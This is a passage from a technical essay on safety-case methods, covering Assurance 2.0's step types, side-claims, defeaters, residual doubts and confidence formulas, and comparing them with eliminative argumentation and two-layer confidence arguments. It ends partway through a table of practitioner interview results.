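BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, used eliminative induction for its 2018 certification. In the company's experience, being able to doubt the structure of an argument as well as its evidence makes a safety case "more honest". The company's six earlier cases, from 2010 to 2016, used GSN and Bayesian belief networks and also satisfied the auditors, so certification alone cannot show that the newer method is better.

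## How does Assurance 2.0 do without a separate confidence argument?

Assurance 2.0 keeps a positive argument as the main structure of a safety case, unlike eliminative argumentation, and gives each kind of doubt a fixed place in or beside that argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) presented the method in *Assurance 2.0* as a stricter version of Claims-Argument-Evidence, the notation from Bloomfield's company, Adelard. The method applies Rushby's earlier view that reasoning steps should be deductive.

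| What a confidence argument would justify | Where Assurance 2.0 puts it |
|---|---|
| That an inference is good enough, or that a hazard list is complete | A side-claim, which is an extra premise of the step |
| That evidence is trustworthy | A side-claim about where the evidence came from |
| That evidence supports the claim | A judgement of the evidence's weight |
| That a method of analysis works | A "theory" outside the argument |
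| That someone has looked for gaps | A record of defeaters and the replies to them |
| That the remaining gaps are acceptable | A list of residual doubts and their risks |

### The five kinds of step

Authors of most safety cases can draw whatever steps they like. In Assurance 2.0 they choose from five, which Bloomfield and Rushby call building blocks:

- *Concretion* replaces a general claim with a more precise one. "The software is correct" becomes "the software satisfies its requirements".
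- *Substitution* derives a claim about one property or model from a claim about another. "The code satisfies the detailed requirements" might support "the code satisfies the high-level requirements".
- *Decomposition* divides a claim over a list, such as components, hazards or periods of time.
- *Calculation* works out a quantity in the higher claim from quantities in the lower ones.
- *Evidence incorporation* connects an item of evidence to a claim about it.

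An argument typically starts with concretion at the top, works down through substitutions to claims about the actual system, and ends with evidence. The short list of step types is meant to spare authors a "bewilderment of choice". It also helps reviewers, because each type of step can fail in a limited number of ways, which they can check.

### A decomposition and its side-claim

Suppose an electrician has installed a new light. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby use this example in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*. In slightly simplified wording, the argument is:

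- Claim: The light is OK.
  - Subclaim: The bulb is OK.
  - Subclaim: The switch is OK.
  - Subclaim: The wiring is OK.
  - Side-claim: These are the only three things that need to be considered.

The side-claim is the missing premise that Rushby wanted authors to state, and it makes the step deductive. Authors draw it to one side because its role is to make the other premises sufficient. Readers can't skip it as they can an ACP, because the top claim has no support until the side-claim does.

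The side-claim for a decomposition over hazards is more demanding. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) requires it to establish that the developers have identified all the hazards and that the argument considers them individually and in combination. An argument about two hazards therefore needs at least three subclaims, one for each hazard alone and one for both together.

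An author might support this side-claim with evidence that a competent team diligently applied an accepted method of hazard analysis. Hawkins and colleagues would put the same evidence in the confidence argument. Assurance 2.0 still allows claims about people and processes, but only where a premise depends on them.

Authors cannot always find the missing premise. While they are still working, they can add an unsupported placeholder that reads "something missing here", which keeps the gap visible and the claim above it unresolved. In a finished case, steps should be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", and the author must record any remaining gap as a doubt.

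### Weighing the evidence

Evidence enters the argument in two steps. Evidence incorporation first supports a claim about what the evidence is ("something measured"). A substitution then leads from that claim to one about what the evidence means ("something useful"). For example, the measured claim might be that tests reached a specified level of coverage, and the useful claim might be that the software contains no unreachable code.

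Bloomfield and Rushby show why the distinction matters with a case from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in planes that had returned from combat and found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage but only 1.11 on the engines. The measured claim was only about planes that had survived, so the higher figure for the fuselage meant that a plane could be hit there and still fly home, not that the fuselage needed more armour. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended putting the armour where there were no holes.

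Doubts about trustworthiness go into a side-claim on the measured claim. For a test, this side-claim covers whether the testers used the real software and followed the procedure, and whether the test oracle was reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that specialised tools should bundle the results with this background information before anyone cites them in the argument.

Whether the measured claim supports the useful one depends on the weight of the evidence, meaning how much the evidence changes confidence in the claim, and not just on how probable the claim is afterwards. Suppose an engineer is already 95% sure that some code is correct, and that a code review has a 95% chance of finding nothing if the code is correct and a 90% chance if it is faulty. After a clean review she should be about 95.25% sure, which is high, but the review raised her confidence by only a quarter of a percentage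 point.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend confirmation measures, which show how much difference the evidence makes. One is the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure from Rushby's testing example. Another comes from the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good:

log [P(E|C) / P(E|not C)]

where E is the evidence and C the claim. With logarithms to base 10, the clean review scores log(0.95/0.90) = 0.02. A test that a correct program passes 95% of the time and a faulty one only 5% of the time scores log(0.95/0.05) = 1.28.

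Bloomfield and Rushby keep Rushby's rule that a claim can serve as a premise once the weight of its evidence crosses a threshold, but they don't fix the threshold or insist on numbers. An assessor may use "low", "medium" and "high" instead, as long as she has considered how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. In one of their examples, the evidence for a test oracle is that it worked well on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed, this evidence shows nothing about how the oracle handles the changed ones, so its weight for the new version is zero.

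The same reasoning favours varied evidence. After many successful tests, another success is to be expected whether or not the software is correct, so an author would do better to look for a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis. Each part of a compound claim also needs its own support. For example, learning that a card is an ace makes it more likely to be the ace of hearts, which is red, but no more likely to be red.

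### Theories outside the argument

Many doubts are about a method rather than a particular system. For example, a reviewer may wonder why a certain kind of testing should reveal unreachable code. In Assurance 2.0, the answer belongs in a *theory*, a separate document that explains how the method works, what can go wrong with it and which claims it can support. Specialists write and review the theory once, and many safety cases can cite it.

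Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with an example by Michael Holloway, in which a teenager, Jon, asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. Holloway's argument that Tim is a safe driver rests on four points: Tim meets the legal requirements, he has had no accidents, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing in his life is making him drive less safely than usual. The father might ask whether these are the right four points. A full answer would need accident statistics and research on young drivers, and that much detail would obscure the argument.

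Bloomfield and Rushby would put that material in a "theory of driving safety by young men". The argument about Tim could keep its four points but would cite the theory to justify them. It would also need side-claims that the theory is credible and that it applies to Tim.

A theory can include a template, a piece of argument with blanks for the details of a system. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) expect large parts of an argument to consist of such templates, ideally "pre-certified" ones. A reviewer then checks whether the theory suits the system and whether the author applied it properly, without examining every step again. This shortens the argument, but somebody still has to write and assess the theory.

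### Raising and resolving a defeater

Side-claims, weights and theories deal with doubts that an author can foresee. For any other doubt, a developer or reviewer can attach a defeater to a claim, a step, an item of evidence or another defeater. The defeater contains its own claim, which can start out as vague as "I think there is something wrong here".

Clarissa/ASCE, the software for Assurance 2.0, treats every step as sound until someone attaches a defeater. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby considered a tick box for approving each step but prefer defeaters because a defeater records the reason for a disagreement.

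To investigate a defeater, someone builds a small argument beneath it. There are two ways to settle the matter:

- *The argument confirms the defeater.* The developer must then correct the safety argument, and perhaps the system too, or accept the problem as a residual doubt if the risk is small enough.
- *The argument refutes the defeater.* Evidence may contradict it, or a second defeater may defeat it. The original argument then stands.

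Either way, the author can mark the defeater as "addressed" and keep it as a comment, which the software can show or hide. A later reviewer with the same worry can then see how the developers dealt with it. Records of confirmed defeaters can be confusing because the argument has since changed, so the author should add a note explaining the original problem and its solution.

### How a defeater affects the claims above it

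Every claim has the status true, false or unsupported. A claim that rests on an ordinary step is true if all its subclaims and its side-claim are true, and otherwise it is unsupported. A defeater overrides this rule, and its effect depends on whether it is an *exact defeater*, meaning that its claim directly negates the claim it points to.

| Status of the defeater's own claim | Effect of an ordinary defeater | Effect of an exact defeater |
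|---|---|---|
| True | The claim it affects becomes unsupported | The claim it points to becomes false |
| Unsupported | The claim it affects becomes unsupported | The claim it points to becomes unsupported |
| False | None | The claim it points to becomes true |

An uninvestigated doubt therefore weakens a claim's status as much as a confirmed one. But even a confirmed ordinary defeater cannot make a claim false, because the defeater may not be the claim's opposite. For example, the testers may have been careless even though the software works perfectly.

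For a similar reason, a false subclaim makes the claim above it unsupported rather than false. If Tim has had an accident, the argument that he is a safe driver fails, but he might still be one. Inferring that he isn't would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

The light shows how these rules work over several levels.

1. At first, the three subclaims and the side-claim are true, so the claim that the light is OK is true.
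2. A reviewer attaches a defeater to the side-claim: the three cases are not enough, because a light that works today may soon fail. The bulb might wear out, the switch might fail, or the wiring might fail. Any one of these would confirm the defeater.
3. The developer answers the worry about the bulb with an exact defeater, "the bulb has a long life", and evidence that the bulb is an LED. The exact defeater is true, so the claim that the bulb will soon wear out is false.
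4. Nobody has investigated the future of the switch or the wiring, so those two claims are unsupported. The reviewer's defeater is therefore unsupported too. That makes the side-claim unsupported, and with it the claim that the light is OK.

The reviewer's point was broader than the bulb, so a good answer about the bulb is not enough to restore the top claim. It is better to define "OK" as working now and for some specified time. The author can then split the argument into a present branch and a future branch, restate the reviewer's three worries as positive claims on the future branch, and mark the defeater as addressed.

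The developer's reply in step 3 made progress because it added a new fact about the bulb. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby warn against replies that only deny the defeater. If one person claims that the light is OK, another denies it, and a third denies the denial, the argument has only returned to the first claim.

GSN's challenges serve much the same purpose, but the GSN standard leaves experts to judge how a challenge affects the rest of the argument. In Assurance 2.0, people judge whether a defeater is relevant and whether the argument beneath it is sound, and fixed rules then determine which other claims are in question. When the 2024 report came out, Clarissa/ASCE could not yet do the part of this reasoning that involves false claims.

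### Room for eliminative argumentation

Exact defeaters also let authors write an eliminative argument within Assurance 2.0. The author attaches "the light is faulty" to "the light is OK", lists everything that could make the light faulty, and refutes each item. The list requires a special kind of decomposition, with parts joined by "or", because any single fault makes the light faulty.

Taken literally, the published rules do not let this argument succeed. A claim that rests on an "or" decomposition is true if the side-claim and at least one of the parts are true, and otherwise it is unsupported. So even after the author has refuted every possible fault, "the light is faulty" is only unsupported, and so is the top claim. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* acknowledges that "false" could safely pass upwards where the lower claims are equivalent to the higher one. The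 software does not allow this because it cannot interpret the wording of claims, and the recommended solution is to add another exact defeater.

Bloomfield and Rushby would rather show that a system is safe than show that it is not unsafe. The two are equivalent in classical logic, but in intuitionistic logic, which is stricter, refuting "the system is unsafe" does not prove that the system is safe. They considered requiring intuitionistic logic but decided that it would be too onerous. Even an ordinary argument over hazards would have trouble meeting this requirement, because nobody can know that a hazard list is complete. Such an argument shows only that the developers know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

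Their preference for positive arguments is therefore informal. It fits their view that a safety case should explain why a system is safe, which a list of refuted objections may not do. They quote their colleague Shankar, who says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". But they accept that evaluators may want to see the debate, so the software can show defeaters that the finished argument no longer needs.

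### When the work can stop

The search for defeaters could go on indefinitely, so Bloomfield and Rushby borrow a stopping rule from the theory of knowledge. A case is *indefeasible* when its developers have dealt with every doubt they identified and are confident that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision. The rule applies to evaluators as well as developers.

A safety case can be indefeasible with known doubts still in it, as long as someone has examined each one and made a conscious decision about it. It is not indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody knows about, or if nobody has addressed some of the known ones.

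Bloomfield and Rushby compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis, which engineers judge by the quality of the method and the diligence of the people using it. Counting defeaters instead would be no more reliable in Assurance 2.0 than in eliminative argumentation. One search method they suggest is to have a different team build a *countercase*, which argues that the top claim is false and needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

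### Residual doubts

Suppose a spacecraft can tolerate two faults, and experience suggests that no mission will meet more. A third fault is still possible, and no argument will rule it out. The author can record this as a residual doubt, assess its risk as likelihood multiplied by consequences, and explain why the risk is acceptable. Under the status rules, an accepted residual doubt counts as a false defeater, so it does not block the claims above it.

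Bloomfield and Rushby sort these doubts by risk:

- A *significant* doubt poses a risk above the threshold for concern. The developer must eliminate or reduce it.
- A *minor* doubt is below the threshold, but many of the same kind might exceed it together.
- A group of minor doubts is *manageable* if its total risk is below the threshold.
- A *negligible* doubt poses so little risk that even many like it stay below the threshold.

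Static analysis shows why the total matters. The tool may raise alarms it cannot resolve, and a human reviewer must decide which are false. Ten such decisions might be acceptable but a hundred might not, because the reviewer's rare mistakes add up. The consequences are also hard to estimate, since nobody knows what each missed bug would do. For now, Bloomfield and Rushby leave both the risks and the threshold to expert review.

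They also give an upper limit for the chance that a claim C is false despite an apparently sound argument:

P(not C) ≤ P(a step lacks a premise) + P(evidence misleads) + P(a step does not apply here)

If these three probabilities were 1%, 2% and 0.5%, the claim would have at most a 3.5% chance of being false. But if the author suspects that a reasoning step is wrong, rather than incomplete or poorly explained, the author cannot treat the doubt as residual and has to resolve it.

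### The sentencing statement

The evaluators write the last document, a *sentencing statement*, in which they declare that the system is adequately safe, that it is unsafe, or that the case is insufficient to decide. They also explain why others should trust this judgement. Under the suggested headings, they should confirm that they understand the system and the decision, found a clear line of reasoning from evidence to claim, and actively explored doubts. They should also identify what evidence could prove the claim wrong and consider their own biases.

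Bloomfield and Rushby sometimes call this "the case about the case". It is the closest thing in Assurance 2.0 to a separate confidence argument, but it comes from the evaluators rather than the developers and has no ACPs linking it to individual steps.

### Putting numbers on confidence

When a claim contains a probability, such as "we are 95% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000", the argument must justify that figure, usually with a statistical theory. In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby instead ask how confident an assessor should be in a claim that contains no probability, such as "the software is correct".

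Their earlier method multiplied the confidence in all the premises. If each step has four premises and confidence in every item at the bottom is 0.99, multiplication gives 0.96 after one level, 0.85 after two and 0.08 after four. The result is nearly always very low for a large argument, and it hardly depends on how the argument works.

The new method treats confidence in a claim as the share of possible concerns about it that the subclaims eliminate. The formula depends on how the subclaims combine to eliminate those concerns. In the table, *c* is confidence in a subclaim, *d* is doubt (1 − *c*), and *w* is the share of the total risk that a subclaim covers. The example has three subclaims, with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 and weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The two conditional probabilities are 0.89 and 0.95.

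| How the subclaims are related | Confidence in the claim above | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse: they support the same claim in independent ways | 1 − *d*₁*d*₂*d*₃ | 0.997 |
| Contained: one covers everything the others cover | the largest *c* | 0.90 |
| Partitioned: each covers a separate part, such as one hazard | *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + *w*₃*c*₃ | 0.865 |
| Cumulative: each depends on the ones before it | *c*₁ × P(*c*₂ given *c*₁) × P(*c*₃ given *c*₁ and *c*₂) | 0.761 |
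| All necessary, with unknown dependence | *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ − 2, or 0 if that is negative | 0.55 |

For a partitioned claim, each *c* is the confidence in one part alone. The assessor multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim and can adjust it again if the inference seems weak.

The cumulative formula suits an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. The claim is that a company will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. To do this, the company must detect a new kind of cyber attack, revise its safety case, and then take the system offline. If confidence in these stages is 48%, 81% and 56%, confidence in the claim is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%. Multiplying the figures is correct here because each one assumes that the earlier stages succeeded.

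Bloomfield and Rushby's main example of diversity is the claim that a program has no unreachable code. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident of this from testing and 90% confident from static analysis. The doubts are 0.05 and 0.10, and their product is 0.005, so the two methods together give 99.5% confidence. The side-claim is that the methods are diverse and independent. If the assessor is 90% confident of that, the final confidence is 0.995 × 0.90, or about 89.6%.

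This result is odd, because testing alone gave 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low, but here the extra evidence has actually lowered confidence. The reason is that multiplying by the side-claim treats the main claim as certainly false whenever the side-claim is false. Hume's calculation about fading confidence had the same gap. If the two methods are not independent, static analysis might add nothing, but the tests would still give 95%. Including that possibility gives

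(0.90 × 0.995) + (0.10 × 0.95) = 0.9905

or about 99%. The published formula is therefore better read as a cautious lower limit than as an estimate.

### Why the numbers come last

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only after the argument has passed a logical check and its defeaters have been resolved or accepted. A weighted average can hide one very weak subclaim among many strong ones. The logical check should catch the weak subclaim first, because a claim that nobody believes cannot serve as a premise. Bloomfield and Rushby think most of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples to other numerical methods arise because those methods skip this check.

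They also see dangers in both avoiding and using numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and a number might have prevented the confusion. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, engineers were seriously worried about seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

In Assurance 2.0, numerical estimates of confidence are mainly useful for comparison. They can show which branch of an argument is weakest, or how much confidence a developer would lose by collecting cheaper evidence for a less critical part. They can also give assessors reason to re-examine the argument, if a claim they had accepted as true has much less support than its neighbours. Bloomfield and Rushby's March 2026 revision still treats indefeasibility and the examination of defeaters as the primary tests,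 and probability as an additional tool.

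## Do the integrated designs meet the same objections?

Eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0 have no separate confidence argument, but their users still answer doubts with arguments, and anyone can doubt those arguments too. The objections to separate confidence arguments may therefore also apply to these integrated designs. The designs may also face the older complaint that led to separate confidence arguments, which was that single arguments had become too long and muddled to review.

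### Does answering a doubt start a new regress?

Suppose a reviewer doubts the insulin pump's hazard list because nobody with clinical experience checked it. The developer asks two diabetes specialists to review the list and records the result as a reply. The reviewer then points out that both specialists treat only adults, and the developer answers that the pump is for adults only. The reviewer could then ask what will stop a parent from giving the pump to a child.

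Goodenough and colleagues admit that people can in principle raise doubts "ad infinitum", and they say this disturbs most people who are new to eliminative argumentation. They answer that every safety case is open to revision when new information appears, and that their method only makes this easier to see and review. This is true, but a defender of the two-layer design could say the same about confidence arguments.

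A better reply is that the designs differ in when an author must write more. Read literally, the two-layer design requires support for every new assertion, even one that nobody doubts, and this rule drives the regress. In a design driven by challenges, an author must support an assertion only when somebody states a doubt about it.

For example, suppose a reviewer raises six doubts and the developer answers them. The reviewer objects to two of the answers, the developer replies to both objections, and the reviewer is satisfied. The work ends after eight replies, although all eight contain assertions that nobody has supported. If each reply contained seven assertions, as the 2011 template for an inference does, the literal rule would require another 56 supporting arguments at this point.

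This difference answers the charge that the author can never finish, because an unsupported assertion is not a fault in the argument until somebody has a reason to doubt it. But neither integrated design relies on challenges alone. Goodenough and colleagues tell authors to look for counterexamples to every claim, reasons to distrust every item of evidence, and exceptions to every inference rule. Taken literally, this applies to the replies as well, so authors must keep looking for doubts without end. That is much less of a burden than endless writing would be, because an author who looks and finds nothing adds nothing to the diagram.

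Assurance 2.0 has a similar rule for side-claims. For example, the side-claim that the hazard list is complete might rest on a record showing that a competent team did the analysis. The step that cites this record can have its own side-claim that the record is genuine, which needs evidence from the company's document control system, and so on. The chain can stop because side-claims are optional and authors may mark a claim as an assumption if they justify it. Authors therefore have to judge where to stop, as they do when they leave out an assurance claim point (ACP).

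Bloomfield and Rushby also acknowledge that refuting a defeater in full can be tedious. An author who is satisfied that the doubt is unfounded may therefore leave the refutation incomplete, explain why in words, and mark the defeater as addressed. This is sensible, but some chains of argument then end in one person's opinion.

The more serious weakness of a challenge-driven design is that a step nobody has questioned looks the same whether the reviewers studied it carefully or never read it. Under the literal two-layer rule, the developer has to write something about every step, however inattentive the reviewers are. Relying on challenges keeps the argument finite, but it makes the argument's quality depend on how well people search for doubts.

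Bloomfield and Rushby's standard of indefeasibility requires confidence that no credible doubt remains. The absence of challenges can't justify that confidence by itself, so at least the claim that people have looked hard enough for doubts needs support, even if nobody questions it.

In the two-layer design, an author could also write a confidence argument only when a reviewer challenges an assertion. This would go further than SCSC's guidance, which already limits confidence arguments to selected assertions.

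### Has anyone found all the doubts?

The claim that people have looked hard enough is much like the 2011 templates' claim that the assurance deficits "have been identified". The keypad example from eliminative argumentation also needs such a claim. One of its defeaters is that the developers may not have identified every relevant design error, and an author can eliminate that defeater only by arguing that the list of errors is complete.

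Answering every doubt on a list does not show that the list is complete. Suppose an author claims that a pump's alarm will sound whenever the tube is blocked, and lists three doubts: the battery may be flat, the speaker wire may be loose, and the pressure sensor may stick. The author eliminates all three for two models of pump. The second model also has a software fault that silences the alarm when the clock passes midnight. The two arguments are identical, each with a count of 3|3, but the claim is true only of the first model.

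If each of the four faults independently has a 5% chance of being present, the chance that a pump has none of them before any work is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Eliminating the three listed faults raises this to 95%. More work on those three cannot raise it further, because the remaining 5% is the chance of the fourth fault, which nobody has thought of.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats a case as incomplete until its developers have dismissed "all potential defeaters" or accepted them as residual doubts. Nobody could know they had met that standard. But the paper also says people should expect to discover new threats after a system is in use, and it proposes a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. It makes more sense to apply the standard to the defeaters that people have identified so far.

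Bloomfield and Rushby would judge the search for defeaters as engineers judge a hazard analysis, by its method and the care taken. This standard is reasonable, but searching for defeaters does not yet have a track record comparable to that of hazard analysis. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that practitioners often struggle to find defeaters systematically, and that some organisations search once while others repeat the search. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* leaves systematic search to a separate report. An argument about the searchers' methods and care is also what Hawkins and colleagues would put in a confidence argument.

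Assurance 2.0 has only five types of step, so Bloomfield and Rushby think somebody could improve the search for defeaters by listing the likely ones for each type and checking every step against the list, perhaps automatically. They mention a similar idea from the study of everyday argument, where Douglas Walton described about 30 common forms of argument, each with its own critical questions. An appeal to expert opinion has six, including how credible the expert is. With a list of likely defeaters, a reviewer of the pump's alarm would know to ask whether a possible cause of failure is missing, but she would still have to work out that the missing cause is the clock.

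Defeaters can also come from a list written outside the project. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a safety case for an autonomous drone with a main argument that the drone is safe and a secondary one that it complies with a published standard. Any objective in the standard that the main argument does not meet becomes a defeater. This can reveal a doubt that nobody on the project had considered, but only if the standard covers it.

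The designs differ in how often an author must claim completeness. The full 2011 templates include the claim once for each inference and twice for each item of context or evidence, so the ten ACPs in the published pump diagrams would need it 17 times. Indefeasibility requires the claim once for the whole case, though some steps also need side-claims about particular lists.

Repeating the same claim 17 times is mostly wasted effort, although considering each document separately may help an author notice a problem. Assurance 2.0 has a clearer advantage with the hazard list, because the list's completeness is a premise of the main argument.

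### Is the case smaller, or has the material moved?

The keypad example allows a rough comparison of size, because Goodenough and colleagues published the same fragment in two forms. The ordinary GSN argument that the markings are unambiguous has three elements: the claim, the design review, and the logs of user errors. The table adds the two-layer version, which uses the evidence template from Hawkins and colleagues.

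| Version of the keypad fragment | Elements |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GSN argument | 3 |
| Confidence map, as published | 14 |
| Confidence map, with a claim to answer each remaining doubt | 19 |
| GSN argument with a full template for both items of evidence | 25, before any deficits |

Eliminative argumentation produces a smaller argument here than the full two-layer design, but the published map is still almost five times as large as the ordinary argument. Nearly all of its extra elements concern this keypad, its users or the evidence about them, so they are more useful than the two-layer design's blank templates, which would suit any device. This comparison covers only one fragment, and someone writing a two-layer argument could replace each template with a short paragraph.

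Assurance 2.0 keeps the main argument short by a different method, which is to limit what goes into it. For example, the argument uses the list of hazards and cites evidence that a competent team followed accepted practice, but the hazard analysis stays in a separate document. Bloomfield and Rushby also want specialised tools to check whether every requirement has a test before the results reach the argument. They state that theories, models and evidence files are still part of the safety case and that somebody must assess them. Assurance 2.0 therefore moves most of this material out of the main argument without removing it from the safety case, much as the two-layer design does with confidence claims.

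The saving comes from reuse. Suppose the justification for a testing method takes 60 elements and ten safety cases need it. Including it in every case takes 600 elements. If the justification is in a shared theory instead, each case needs only two side-claims (that the theory is credible and that it applies to this system) and an item of evidence for each. The total is then 60 + (10 × 4) = 100. If only one case uses the theory, the total is 64, slightly more than including the justification directly.

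Reuse also has a drawback, because a mistake in the theory affects all ten cases, and reviewers of those cases need not re-examine a theory that others have already certified. Reuse is not unique to Assurance 2.0 either, since a two-layer author could link many ACPs to one shared confidence argument about the testing method.

### Is the sentencing statement a confidence argument?

The sentencing statement, in which evaluators explain their decision on the system, further strengthens the similarity to the two-layer design. An evaluator who follows Bloomfield and Rushby's suggested headings explains, for the whole case, why the argument deserves belief, what doubts people looked for, and why the remaining doubts are acceptable. An author explains much the same things at a single ACP.

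This functions as a confidence argument under another name. Bloomfield and Rushby more or less concede this by calling it a "case about the case". They also expect different assessors to prepare their own versions. An auditor might concentrate on whether the developers followed the regulations, and a technical evaluator on how the system works.

The objection about size has little force against a confidence argument written by an evaluator, because this approach does not require a separate argument for every assertion. An evaluator is also a better author than the developers, because an evaluator can be independent, whereas developers have an obvious interest in concluding that their own safety argument deserves belief.

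The sentencing statement is still open to doubt. Under one suggested heading, the evaluator states that she has "considered and addressed biases and fallacies", which is easy to write but hard for anyone else to check. A regulator could reasonably ask her to support that claim, and the support would be a further argument about the evaluation of the case.

### Can anyone read an argument full of doubts?

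Hawkins and colleagues complained of "voluminous, rambling, ad infinitum arguments" in which authors mixed claims about safety with anything that might raise confidence. Eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0 put both kinds of claim back into one structure, so the same problem could return.

Defeaters give authors a stricter test for what to include. Each defeater must challenge a particular part of the argument, and each reply must answer that defeater, so general reassurance has no obvious place. However, this test does not exclude trivial doubts.

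Arguments with several levels of defeaters are also hard to follow because each level reverses the direction of the argument. In the example of the newly installed light, "the bulb has a long life" helps the claim that the light is OK. It defeats the claim that the bulb will soon wear out, which supports a defeater of the side-claim. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby explain that an argument under an odd number of defeaters is negative and one under an even number is positive. A reader can keep track of this for a light bulb, but it would be much harder in an argument with hundreds of elements.

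The software for Assurance 2.0 colours defeaters red and can hide them together with the arguments beneath them. Hiding them also suits people who think evaluators should judge a finished argument independently of its developers. When the defeaters are hidden, the reader sees a short main argument with the doubts stored out of view, which is what the two-layer design was meant to provide. When they are visible, the 2011 complaint about length still applies.

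### Doubts that make a weak case look strong

A long list of refuted doubts can give a false impression of thoroughness. Suppose an author has eliminated two of three serious doubts, for a count of 2|3. Adding 17 trivial doubts and eliminating them all changes the count to 19|20, but the third serious doubt remains. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people can game the number of resolved defeaters by adding ones that differ only trivially.

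Goodenough and colleagues advise counting only the doubts that remain. This prevents someone from inflating confidence by adding trivial doubts, but it doesn't prevent the simpler trick of leaving out the serious doubt, which changes the count to 19|19, with no doubts remaining.

Separate confidence arguments have the same weakness: the 2011 pump example gives its word processor far more attention than a Bluetooth attack.

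*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) calls defeaters "confidence-inflating" if they make a case look stronger than it is, but doesn't measure how common they are. One of the works it cites on the subject is a later version of Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), which examines twelve ways of calculating confidence and finds that some can give implausible results. None of the twelve works by counting eliminated defeaters, so the paper is only indirect evidence of the problem.

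As a remedy, Gohar and colleagues propose a standard form, the Defeater Card, for each doubt. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for good records, and arranged the form under six questions:

- *What* part of the argument does the doubt affect, and how did it come to light?
- *Why* does it matter, what does it assume, and how serious is it?
- *Who* raised or reviewed it, and what expertise do they have?
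- *When* does the problem occur?
- *Where* in the system, and under what operating conditions, does it occur?
- *How* will the developers deal with it, how reliable is their solution, and what risk remains?

The "why" section is the main protection against trivial defeaters. The author must give a reason for including a doubt or later dismissing it, so a reviewer can see when the reason is weak. Gohar and colleagues also found several defeaters in the literature that were too vague to be useful, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work". The form is meant to make authors explain how the failure would happen.

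One of their two case studies concerns a drone that must detect and avoid other aircraft beyond its operator's view. The safety argument assumes that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. According to the card, badly calibrated sensors can instead reinforce each other's errors, and the drone may then alternate between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The card also lists radar clutter and glare among the possible causes of trouble. The proposed solution stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which should help with glare but would not correct the calibration or remove the clutter. A reviewer could easily spot this mismatch on the card, but would not see it in a one-line defeater marked "resolved".

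Gohar and colleagues keep the cards outside the diagram because putting so much detail in the safety case "quickly becomes unwieldy and degrades readability". Hawkins and colleagues moved confidence claims out of the safety argument for a similar reason. A card is in effect a small confidence argument about one doubt, and its field for the reliability of the solution can raise further doubts. The card's fixed form limits how much an author writes about each of them.

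The cards could still add a lot of work. Each has 17 fields, apart from reference details and notes, so the 127 doubts in the Open PCA pump review would require more than 2,000 fields. Gohar and colleagues accept that authors must balance completeness against time and cost. They recommend starting with systems that change often and have separate development and maintenance teams, because the maintainers would otherwise have to guess why the developers dismissed a doubt.

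They also acknowledge that the cards don't prevent "defeater hacking", in which authors leave out, misclassify or selectively include doubts to make a case look robust. A card can explain why somebody dismissed a doubt only if somebody wrote the doubt down. They suggest using software to look for missing doubts in system logs and records of past failures, and asking outsiders to assess the result.

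## Has anyone shown that one design works better?

The arguments about regress, size and readability don't settle whether reviewers catch more flaws with one design than with the other. Researchers could test this by writing the same safety case in both designs, giving each version to a similar group of reviewers, and counting the flaws each group finds.

The papers that introduced the designs report no experiment testing whether one works better than another. Diemert's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Victoria, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, lists five earlier studies of people who work on assurance cases. Each study used interviews or questionnaires and had between 9 and 52 participants. Diemert adds his own interviews, which to his knowledge are the first empirical work on how practitioners use methods for assessing confidence.

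### What the designs' own authors observed

Hawkins and colleagues support the two-layer design only with their "preliminary experience", which they say brought "the expected benefits". One of these, a smaller core safety argument, follows almost by definition, because removing confidence claims from a safety argument shortens it. The other, greater clarity, is a more interesting claim, but they don't say who judged it, how many arguments they compared, or whether anyone outside the team read them.

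Ayoub and colleagues used nearly the same words about a different method, one for calculating confidence. In their paper, as quoted by Graydon and Holloway, "preliminary experience" also revealed "the expected benefits". People who expect their own method to help will find it hard to notice when it doesn't.

The evidence for integrated designs has a similar weakness. The Open PCA pump review, for example, included no comparison with a separate confidence argument.

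### What practitioners use

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* and the thesis describe the same interviews. The researchers invited 29 people through their professional networks and interviewed 19, all of whom had worked on real assurance cases. They averaged 16 years of experience in assurance, in industries such as cars, aviation, defence and rail. Sixteen had reviewed assurance cases and 14 had written them.

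One interviewer asked everyone the same questions, and two analysts separately labelled each passage of the transcripts by topic. Their detailed labels agreed 58% of the time before they discussed them and 97% afterwards. The table shows how many participants had used some of the methods they mentioned. Diemert reports the smallest groups as "two or fewer" to protect participants' privacy.

| Method | Participants, out of 19 |
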